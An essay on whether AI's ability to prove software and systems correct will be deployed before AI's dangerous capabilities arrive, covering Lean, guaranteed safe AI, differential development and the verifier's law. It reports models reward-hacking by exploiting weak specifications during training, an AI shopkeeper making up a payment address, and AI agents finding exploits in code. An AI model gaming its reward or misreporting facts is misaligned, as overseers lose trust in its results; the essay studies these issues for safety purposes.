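# Whether AI's Ability to Verify Systems Will Arrive Before Its Dangerous Capabilities

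## What formal verification is and what would have to come first

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modeled, meets a precise statement of what it should do, called a specification. Computer scientists have verified compilers, parts of chips and at least one operating-system kernel, seL4. But proofs on that scale took specialists years, and nearly all software still runs without one. Since late 2025, AI systems have become good at writing such proofs. They have also become good at breaking into software, and researchers worry that they might help someone make biological weapons or act on their own beyond human control. The question is whether the ability to prove systems secure will arrive, and be applied to real systems, before the abilities that threaten them.

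Verification has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof can show whether a program matches its specification, but not whether the specification was the right one to choose.

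### The third item of a list

Suppose a function, a small piece of a program that turns an input into an output, is meant to return the third item of a list. If the list has only two items, a careless version written in a language such as C reads whatever is in memory after the list, which could be somebody's password. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was a mistake of this type. It exposed the private communications of millions of users and survived two years of code review (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*).

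A tester would run the function on many lists and check the answers. Fuzzing does this with randomly generated inputs, often millions of them. But if every list in the batch has three items or more, every run passes and the flaw goes undetected. There are infinitely many lists and a tester can only sample them, so fuzzing never shows that no bugs remain. Even so, Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes leaving formal methods for fuzzing after twelve years, because fuzzing worked on programs of millions of lines and found bugs that developers went on to fix.

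A proof covers every list at once. Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, meaning software in which people write proofs and a machine checks them (Rocq and Isabelle are others). Its introductory textbook works through this very function. With the names changed, the safe version looks like this:

```
def third (items : List String) (enough : items.length > 2) : String :=
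  items[2]
```

The first pair of brackets holds the list. The second holds `enough`, a proof that the list has more than two items, which any code that calls the function must also supply. The expression `items.length > 2` is the proposition to be proved, a statement that may be true or false, and not a check that runs with the program. On the last line, `items[2]` fetches the third item, since programmers count from zero.

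When a programmer calls the function on a list of hedgehog, deer and snail, a helper program (called a tactic in Lean) can construct the proof that 3 is greater than 2. If the list contains only a rabbit, Lean reports that the proposition is false and does not compile the call. If the programmer removes the requirement for a proof, Lean rejects the function itself, because an arbitrary list may not have a third item. Lean does all these checks before the program runs. For arrays, which are similar to lists, a lookup with such a proof needs no bounds check at run time, according to Lean's documentation.

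The proof checker, which Lean's developers call the kernel, is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. De Moura, who is Lean's chief architect and so has a stake in the matter, says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long. The tactics can be complicated and buggy because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

### What remains on trust

The specification in the example requires only that the function never read past the end of the list. If the function used `items[0]` instead of `items[2]`, it would return the hedgehog, but Lean would still accept it, because a list with more than two items has a first one. To rule this out, somebody has to write a stronger specification that requires the result to equal the third item. According to Lean's reference manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it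 is the intended statement."

A proof also depends on the formal model, the mathematical description of the system to which it applies. A list in Lean's logic, for example, does not include how long operations on it take. De Moura imagines an encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so that someone timing it could work out the key. A proof that the library computes the right outputs would not rule out this flaw. That would require a model that includes timing and a specification that timing must not depend on the key.

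Proof checkers have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a programming error led Lean's kernel to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026. The developers fixed the error within an hour of the bug report. Running every proof through several independently written checkers makes such accidents much less likely, because a false proof must then pass all of them.

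A verified program also depends on the software and hardware that run it. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a very widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing any input under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described how another AI agent attacked this library with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside that code. One was in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program relies. Attackers have also got into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical behavior of the hardware, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in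 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

I would not read the zlib episode as a defeat for proof.

 The attack failed where the proofs applied and succeeded where they stopped, which also tells defenders where to look next.

### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. This suits language models, which quickly produce plausible attempts but get many of them wrong. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof, and only some computing time is wasted. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) makes the same point about Rocq, where the certificate of correctness comes from the kernel regardless of what wrote the proof. Donaldson quotes the slogan "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds this sort of work.

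In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a division of labor he calls "vericoding". A person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker confirms the proof.

The arrangement depends on who writes the theorem. *LARK* (2026), a system for verifying AI-written programs for graphics chips, fixes the theorem before the program exists, so an AI's mistake can only make a proof fail. If the AI also wrote the theorem, it could prove something true but irrelevant, and users would again have to trust the AI. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones and recommends a strict procedure for both. Someone trustworthy writes a file of theorem statements without proofs. The AI submits its solution, and a separate tool confirms that the statements match exactly, builds the proof in isolation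 and runs it through several checkers.

Some teams have handed most of the work of formal verification to AI. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the theories, proofs and code. No human reviews the code or the proofs, but a manifest lists what users must still trust.

AI helps more with proofs that people used to write by hand than with the branch of formal verification that was already automatic. Model checking, for example, explores every state a system can reach, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components with ten states each allow up to 10²⁰ combinations. Donaldson doubts that AI changes this fundamentally, as no language model can reduce that number.

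### Guaranteed safe AI

Unlike the list function, an AI system that drives a car or gives medical advice has effects beyond its output. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out what a proof about such a system would need. Their family of proposals, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and the specification should encode levels of risk that society has ideally settled by collective deliberation.

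The guarantee can be stronger or weaker, and the paper grades each part on its own scale.

| Part | Weak end | Middle | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved faithful to physical law, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None, or the verdict of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
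| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or ad hoc tests | Fuzzing, with or without a view of the system's internals | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only the top three levels of the verifier scale, 8 to 10, count as strong guarantees. Verifying the list function to this standard takes little effort because its specification is one hand-written rule about inputs and needs no model of the world.

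Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. In their simple example, a proof covers n steps of an AI's operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even if the proof has no errors.

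They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models of the world are possible. This second answer is weaker because the framework requires a model that people can inspect, and a model inside a neural network may be accurate enough to act on even if nobody can audit it. They acknowledge that an accurate model of human behavior may not be interpretable.

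### Which capability, which system, which threat

Verification-relevant capabilities are the AI abilities needed to secure systems by proof: writing specifications, building formal models and producing proofs. Under its *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA asks the teams it funds for working, security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A team that can prove theorems but cannot say what an attacker might do would therefore not qualify.

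Dangerous capabilities are AI abilities that could cause or enable catastrophic harm, chiefly through hacking, biological weapons or AI systems acting beyond human control. There is less agreement on where to draw the line. Dalrymple and colleagues borrowed a scale that the AI developer Anthropic published in 2023. A model at the second level might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be little more useful than what a search engine or textbook offers. A model at the third level substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse above that baseline or shows a low-level ability to act autonomously. The scale is dated and its higher levels were only a sketch, but it is useful because it judges how dangerous an ability is by what it adds to what people could already do.

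In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science, interacts only with a theorem prover and knows little of the outside world. They thought such a system might do expert verification work without being much of a threat. But Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, wrote the verified zlib with no special training in theorem proving, and a Claude agent later attacked the code. Proving and bug-hunting therefore appeared in the same family of models, which makes it harder to release the first while holding back the second, though this one case does not show that a narrow prover would fail.

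Even a clear lead in capability would not decide the outcome, because proving software correct protects nobody until the proved software is running. The dates to compare are the protection date, when a class of systems is running in verified form, and the threat date, when attackers can use the capability those systems must withstand. The adoption lag is the time between having a working tool and reaching the protection date. For example, a verified zlib exists, but countless systems contain the original C version. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a June 2026 appeal for applicants to ARIA's programme, compares the work of hardening critical software to Y2K, the worldwide repair of date handling before the year 2000.

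The expected date for dangerous AI capabilities also changes. ARIA revised its plans in 2026 partly because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, according to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*.

Both dates depend on the system and the threat, and they can differ between threats even for a single machine. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesizer, which builds genetic material to order, that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets. If the forbidden sequences are a fixed list, the proof is largely about software and hardware. Proving that the same machine will refuse any sequence that could harm human health is a different kind of task, because the world model must then relate molecular structure to disease, including diseases nobody has seen yet. Verification could therefore arrive in good time to stop someone from ordering a known virus,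 but far too late to stop someone from ordering a newly designed one.

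## The case for changing the order in which capabilities arrive

The dates when protections and threats arrive depend partly on what people fund, install and restrict, so people could try to change which comes first. Differential development means trying to do this by speeding up protective technologies or slowing down dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. An online summary, *Differential technological development*, collects his statements of the idea up to 2019.

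### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

One of Bostrom's examples was nanotechnology, which might produce weapons that copy themselves. He wanted defenses in use before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people have it.

Speeding up all capabilities equally would not have the same effect as changing their order. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the summary quotes, imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. In his example, life in the nineteenth century would be much better, but in the long run all the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

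The principle can also lead to surprising recommendations. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) among the technologies to develop early. He reasoned that it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the principle into a proposal for governments and research funders. It describes three kinds of technology that reduce the risks of another technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies lower its risks without modifying it, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. Formal verification could provide all three. A checker that blocks an AI's actions unless they come with a proof of safety is a safety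 technology. A verified web server is a defensive technology, because it gives an attacker's AI fewer flaws to exploit without changing the AI itself. Ordinary, verified software that does a neural network's job would be a substitute.

Their precedent is low-emission technology, which countries have advanced to curb climate change. The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and have some influence over when it arrives. In the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they conclude that both are "sometimes viable". They also think the approach can help after a harmful technology has spread widely, so a defense can be useful even if it arrives after the threat.

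Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, took up the idea in *My techno-optimism*, an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin calls his version d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It adds the political condition that defenses should work without a central authority, because that authority may itself become the danger. Formal verification fits this condition well, since anyone with a copy of a proof can check it. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), lists formal verification among the technologies that are making much better cybersecurity possible.

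The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. His first essay was mainly about speeding up good technologies, which might be enough if strong AI were half a century away. But critics argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, is three years away and superintelligence another three, people must also slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin responded by proposing legal liability and an emergency cut in the world's computing power, but he regards both as stopgaps because, by his estimate, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

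*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, suggests that outside help could speed up some AI tools more than others. Companies tend to build an obviously profitable tool soon after it becomes possible, so outside help might bring it forward by only weeks or months. A tool with weaker commercial appeal might arrive many months or even years earlier with such help. Forethought thinks that even small speedups "could flip the ordering of key capabilities" when AI is improving quickly.

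Forethought suggests four ways to speed up a useful tool:

- Collect training data for the task and build reliable tests of performance.
- Write supporting software that gets more out of existing models.
- Persuade AI companies or governments to give the task more computing power.
- Remove barriers that have nothing to do with AI, such as awkward interfaces or institutions that are not ready to use the tool.

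A single group can usually start on any of these alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often requires consensus.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for proof

Most of these proposals treat formal verification as one protective technology among many, but Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call it the only path to controllable AGI. They reason that no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or do something that a proof rules out, so people can accept proofs from an AI they do not trust. The proof checker can be even smaller than Lean's, since one for Metamath, another formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

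They then argue that any system without a proof of safety is at risk. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because a system can be safe even if nobody has found the proof, and a way to violate a property may exist but be useless in practice. For example, no proof can rule out an attacker guessing the 128-bit key to an encrypted file, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try. Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger argument is that without an explicit proof, people have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a hostile AI could manipulate.

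They were optimistic in 2023 that AI would soon find such proofs, because it had already mastered chess and Go, which also involve enormous searches. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but splitting a proof into parts makes the search far smaller. If a proof of length 2n has 2²ⁿ candidates, searching for its two halves separately leaves only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. A language model can help by suggesting where to split.

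Their plan would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make the chips and the supply chains behind them. The chips would run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys the rules. Whoever controlled these chips could also limit how fast frontier AI advances, so verified hardware might postpone the threat date as well as protect existing systems.

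The AI itself is the hardest thing to verify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this and expect that most powerful verified systems will not be neural networks. Instead, an AI would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove that the code is safe. But they concede that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and by then it might be too late. They hope that other AI systems, with full access to the network, could extract the knowledge sooner. Protecting a laboratory's computers does not require extracting knowledge from a network, so that part of their plan is more plausible in the near term.

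### The timing condition

For one class of systems and one threat, the protection date is a sum:

**protection date = date AI can do the proofs + time to specify and model + time to produce the proofs + time to deploy**

Protection arrives in time only if this date comes before the threat date.

The terms need separate treatment because progress on one may not help the others. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects that as AI automates proofs, the challenge will move to defining the specification, which still takes expertise and careful thought. Deployment has other obstacles. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, warns that even where a fix exists, problems with distribution, integration, organizational capacity and cost can delay or prevent its adoption.

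Suppose that in October 2026 AI becomes able to do the proofs for a certain kind of industrial controller. Suppose also that engineers then need three months to write the specification and the formal model, the AI needs one month to produce the proofs, and operators need 36 months to install the verified version. The protection date would be February 2030.

| Change to the example | Protection date | Time saved |
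|---|---|---|
| None | February 2030 | – |
| Halve the proof time | Mid-January 2030 | Two weeks |
| Finish the specification and model before October 2026 | November 2029 | 3 months |
| Halve the deployment time | August 2028 | 18 months |

Even an AI that produced the proofs instantly would save only a month. If attackers could use the matching capability from January 2029, protection would come 13 months too late. Either cutting deployment to 22 months or delaying the threat by 14 months would close the gap.

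The example treats deployment as a single date, but operators replace machines gradually, and some have protection years before others. It also assumes that the dates are known, when the threat date is usually a guess.

Faster AI progress can make the problem worse. Suppose that, at the current pace, the dangerous capability would arrive 40 months after the ability to do the proofs. The remaining work in the example also takes 40 months, so defenders would finish just as the threat arrives. If AI progress doubled in speed, the threat would arrive after 20 months, but operators would still need 36 months to replace their controllers. Defenders would be at least 16 months late, even if specification and proof took no time. AI progress may speed up attacks and proofs while leaving factory maintenance schedules much as they were, whereas in Christiano's thought experiment the whole world moves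 forward together.

### If technologies arrive in a fixed order

Funding verification would be pointless if technologies arrived in the same order whatever anyone did. Bostrom considers a version of this worry, the technological completion conjecture, which states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide. He replies that even if this is true, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He also observes that researchers almost never call funding futile when a government proposes to increase it.

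Bostrom's reply shows that changing the order would be valuable, but not that anyone can do it. Forethought's distinction between profitable and neglected tools is more helpful for judging whether anyone can. If companies are already competing to build better theorem provers, a charity that funds another one may speed up progress by only a few weeks. Hardly anyone makes money by writing a specification for an old water-treatment controller, so the same funds might speed up that work much more.

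Incentives could also speed up deployment. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, frames the general problem as how to align a liberal society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential development. So far, the case that the order can be changed rests mostly on arguments like these and on the climate precedent. But low-emission technology has had decades to develop, and AI defenders may not have that long.

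### Better provers may be better attackers

An AI that is better at proving programs correct may also be better at breaking them. Category Labs used AI to verify C++ code in software for the Monad blockchain, and its paper *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that frontier models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to construct proofs in Rocq. Attempting a proof exposes bugs because the proof gets stuck where the program violates its specification. A defender can then repair the flaw, but an attacker with the same code can exploit it. By Bostrom's standard, a development that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security.

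*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, argues that if AI can automate proofs, defenders may no longer have to race to patch the next vulnerability. An attacker's discovery loses its value once somebody fixes the flaw, but a proof rules out every flaw that would violate the specification, including those only a future model could find.

The reply is right about the long run, but attackers benefit sooner. An attacker can use a flaw the day an AI finds it, while a defender has to wait for deployment. If that takes the 36 months assumed above, an AI that became equally good at attack and defence would help attackers for three years before the defenders' lasting advantage took full effect, although defenders could patch some flaws in the meantime. Better general reasoning may bring forward both the date AI can do the proofs and the threat date, leaving the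 gap in the timing condition unchanged. Specifications, formal models and help with installation are therefore a safer investment than general reasoning ability, because they shorten the defenders' delay and help attackers much less.

### Attackers go around what is verified

In 2026, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, after compromising a single outside service that confirmed messages. The service signed a forged message, and the code then ran as written. Runtime Verification, which also sells formal methods, uses this case in *AI is making software harder to secure* to argue that break-ins happen at assumptions nobody treated as critical. Likewise, the bugs found by the AI agent that attacked the verified zlib library were outside the proved code.

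Partial verification can therefore achieve very little. Suppose, with invented prices, that breaking into a company costs $10,000 through a flaw in its server, $12,000 through a flaw in its database and $200,000 by bribing an employee. Verifying only the server raises the cost of the cheapest attack to $12,000. Verifying the database as well raises it to $200,000. The company's protection date is thus the date when the last cheap route closes, which may be long after the first verified program is running.

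Partial verification still narrows down where weaknesses can be. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that once a proof shows that a program meets its specification, attackers can no longer exploit a mismatch between the two. They have to look for places where the specification fails to describe the world, or for side channels, such as the time the program takes to run.

Designers can also choose which part of a system to verify so that an attacker who bypasses it gains less. According to a news summary from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2026), Buterin recommends a small, secure core that engineers verify with AI's help. He recommends keeping less trusted software in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. If the core controls everything valuable, an attacker who breaks into a sandbox still has to get past the core. But designers have to decide correctly what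 belongs in the core, which at KelpDAO would have included the outside service that signed the forged message.

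## Why AI improves fastest at tasks that can be checked, and why hacking is one of them

AI models are getting better at both proving software correct and attacking it, partly because of how AI companies train them. A language model first learns to continue human-written text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Human graders can assign the scores, but they are slow and expensive, and a persuasive wrong answer can fool them. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on checkable tasks, where a program can judge answers quickly, cheaply and reliably.

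### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, is a clear example. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers had little to train it on, because people have written few formal proofs. Ordinary mathematical writing is far more plentiful, but models that learn from it often produce plausible steps that are wrong. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the system got around this:

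1. A language model, the formalizer, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, put the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems.
2. Another model, the solver, searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement by trying out possible steps in Lean.
3. Lean accepted or rejected the result.
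4. Each proof that Lean accepted became training material, which made the solver more likely to find similar steps again.
5. The improved solver moved on to problems that had been too hard for it, and the cycle repeated.

The solver learns with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes proving as a similar game. The position is the set of facts proved so far and the current goal, a move is a proof tactic, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

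AlphaProof can tolerate bad translations because it looks for disproofs as well as proofs. A mistranslated problem is often a false statement, and a solver that could only look for proofs would waste time on it. AlphaProof can disprove it and learn from the disproof.

AlphaProof kept training during the Olympiad. It generated variations of a contest problem and learned from those it could prove, until it solved the original. Many of the variations were easier than the original. Rute (2024), writing on a forum for Lean users, repeats examples from a podcast interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit.

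Easier problems help because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. The arithmetic is simplest in a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, used to train models to write verified programs. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training program compares each attempt with the group. In its simplest form:

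**advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward**

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model does not change. At a success rate of 0.1%, less than 1% of groups of eight include a success. For an easier variant with a success rate of 30%, about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures.

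### What a checker is worth

A checker is also useful after training, because it lets a model succeed by trying many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being a correct proof, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct proof in 3,000 attempts is

**1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 is a useful prover if its proofs can be checked automatically. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read 3,000 candidates to find about three correct proofs. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, an open-source system, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. By the same formula, that many attempts would give a 95% chance of success even if only one in 8,500 were correct. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they are not, since a model that lacks the key idea may lack it every time.

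A checker can also give a model more than a pass or fail result. Tan built a system in Lean that splits a proof into smaller goals and uses the checker's error messages to repair failed attempts. Without further training of the model, the system solved 69.2% of a small set of verified-programming tasks, up from 46.2% when the model repaired its attempts directly. It did poorly on tasks from a real cryptography library.

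All this depends on the checker being right. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Among 3,000 attempts, it would accept the three correct proofs and about 30 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. The table gives this share for other cases.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Checker wrongly accepts 1% | Checker wrongly accepts 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
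| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, which are the problems a company most wants its model to learn from. The 1% error rate would also grow during training, because ten out of every eleven rewards would go to wrong answers and the model would learn to produce more of the wrong answers that pass.

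Errors of this size occur even when experts write the questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an error rate of about 40% in the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Written proofs can also look right when they are wrong. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

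### Proofs of the wrong theorem

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it can only check a proof of the statement it is given. Suppose a hard problem is about numbers greater than 10 and less than 100, and the formalizer mixes up the signs and writes "less than 10 and greater than 100". No number fits that description, so every claim about such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. The solver then receives the full reward without solving the original problem. At the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand, so AlphaProof could not score points this way.

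Tan had this problem when training models in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification alongside the code and an automated solver checks that the code meets it. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems, much as the list function could meet its specification and still return the wrong item.

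Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their programs using the solver's feedback. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two experiments used different tasks and methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from cheating. But the pass rate more than tripled, so the models were learning more than how to cheat. Good specifications are therefore useful both for training an AI and, later, for protecting a system.

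### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this experience into a general rule in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). Wei first observes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, while others are harder to check than to do. A summary by the blogger NOTA6, *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("Everything that is easy to verify will be done by AI", 2026), gives the example of a scientific hypothesis, which takes little time to propose but may take years to test.

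Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions for a task to be easy to check:

- There is an objectively right or wrong answer.
- Checking one answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
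- The result has little noise and closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

The "law" is a rule of thumb, since nobody has a unit for measuring how checkable a task is. Formal proof doesn't meet the last condition, because a proof either passes or fails. AlphaProof made up for this by practicing on easier variations of a problem, which gave it intermediate successes to learn from.

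People can make a task easier to check. Mathematics problems become easy to check once somebody writes an answer key, and programming becomes easier to check with a thorough set of tests. Similarly, a specification for a water-treatment controller would let companies train an AI to make the controller safe.

### A working exploit passes the same test

An exploit is an input or a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner forbids. An engineer can test one by putting a long random string on a computer in an isolated network and telling an AI to retrieve it. If the AI returns the string, the attack worked, because the string is too long to guess. The engineer can then restore the computer from a copy and run the test again, or run thousands of copies at once. A grader can also give partial credit for crashing a program, which is often a step toward controlling it.

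Hacking thus meets Wei's conditions at least as well as formal proof does. Laboratory biology and the writing of specifications do much worse.

| Task | Clear right answer | Time per check | Many checks at once | Noise | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a formal statement | Yes | Usually seconds or minutes | Yes | Very low | Little |
| Break into a test computer | Yes | Usually seconds or minutes | Yes | Very low | Some |
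| Make a new laboratory procedure work | Often | Days to months | Only as far as staff and equipment allow | High | Some |
| Write the right specification | Depends on what people want | As long as experts need to review it | Few | High | Some |

Proofs and hacks can both be checked, so checkability alone gives neither an advantage, but training tasks for hacking are easier to supply. Any program that people can download is a possible target, and an attack can be tested by running it against the program. Before an AI can practice proving that program secure, somebody has to write a specification and a formal model. Attackers also need only one flaw, whereas a proof must cover every case.

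An AI company could train its models on proofs and leave out exploits, but that may not hold back their hacking skill for long. According to Tan, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, without any explicit security training. Its hacking skill came from getting better at understanding code, reasoning step by step and using tools. A model needs the same skills to prove things about software, and companies improve them by training models on ordinary programming, which automatic tests can check.

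Defenders can also use checkable exploits. Once an AI has found a working attack, a program can check whether a patch stops it and whether the software still passes its old tests. This speeds up the repair of known flaws.

Feedback is much slower in biology. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments at a time, each experiment takes two weeks, and one design in a thousand works. Testing 3,000 designs would take 60 weeks. A computer that checks one proof per second could check 3,000 proofs in 50 minutes. If the experiment also gave a false positive for 5% of the designs that don't work, only about 2% of the apparent successes would be real, and the laboratory would have to retest every apparent success to find them.

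Because biological experiments are slow, there is reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at designing new biological agents than at hacking. Slow experiments offer much less protection against an AI that helps someone carry out a procedure already in the scientific literature. The model can learn the procedure from text, and a company can test the model's knowledge with exam questions that have known answers.

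### The jagged frontier

If AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, its abilities should be uneven. It would excel at some tasks and fail at others that look no harder to people, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, traces the phrase to Ethan Mollick, a coauthor of a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. One of Toner's examples is an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes made up the address for payments, sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

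Models have improved greatly since then, but their abilities are still uneven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that the best model scored 56% on a test in which AI works alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. In another test, models played a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they learned from experience.

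OpenAI published some of the most detailed recent figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its own researchers use AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
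| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

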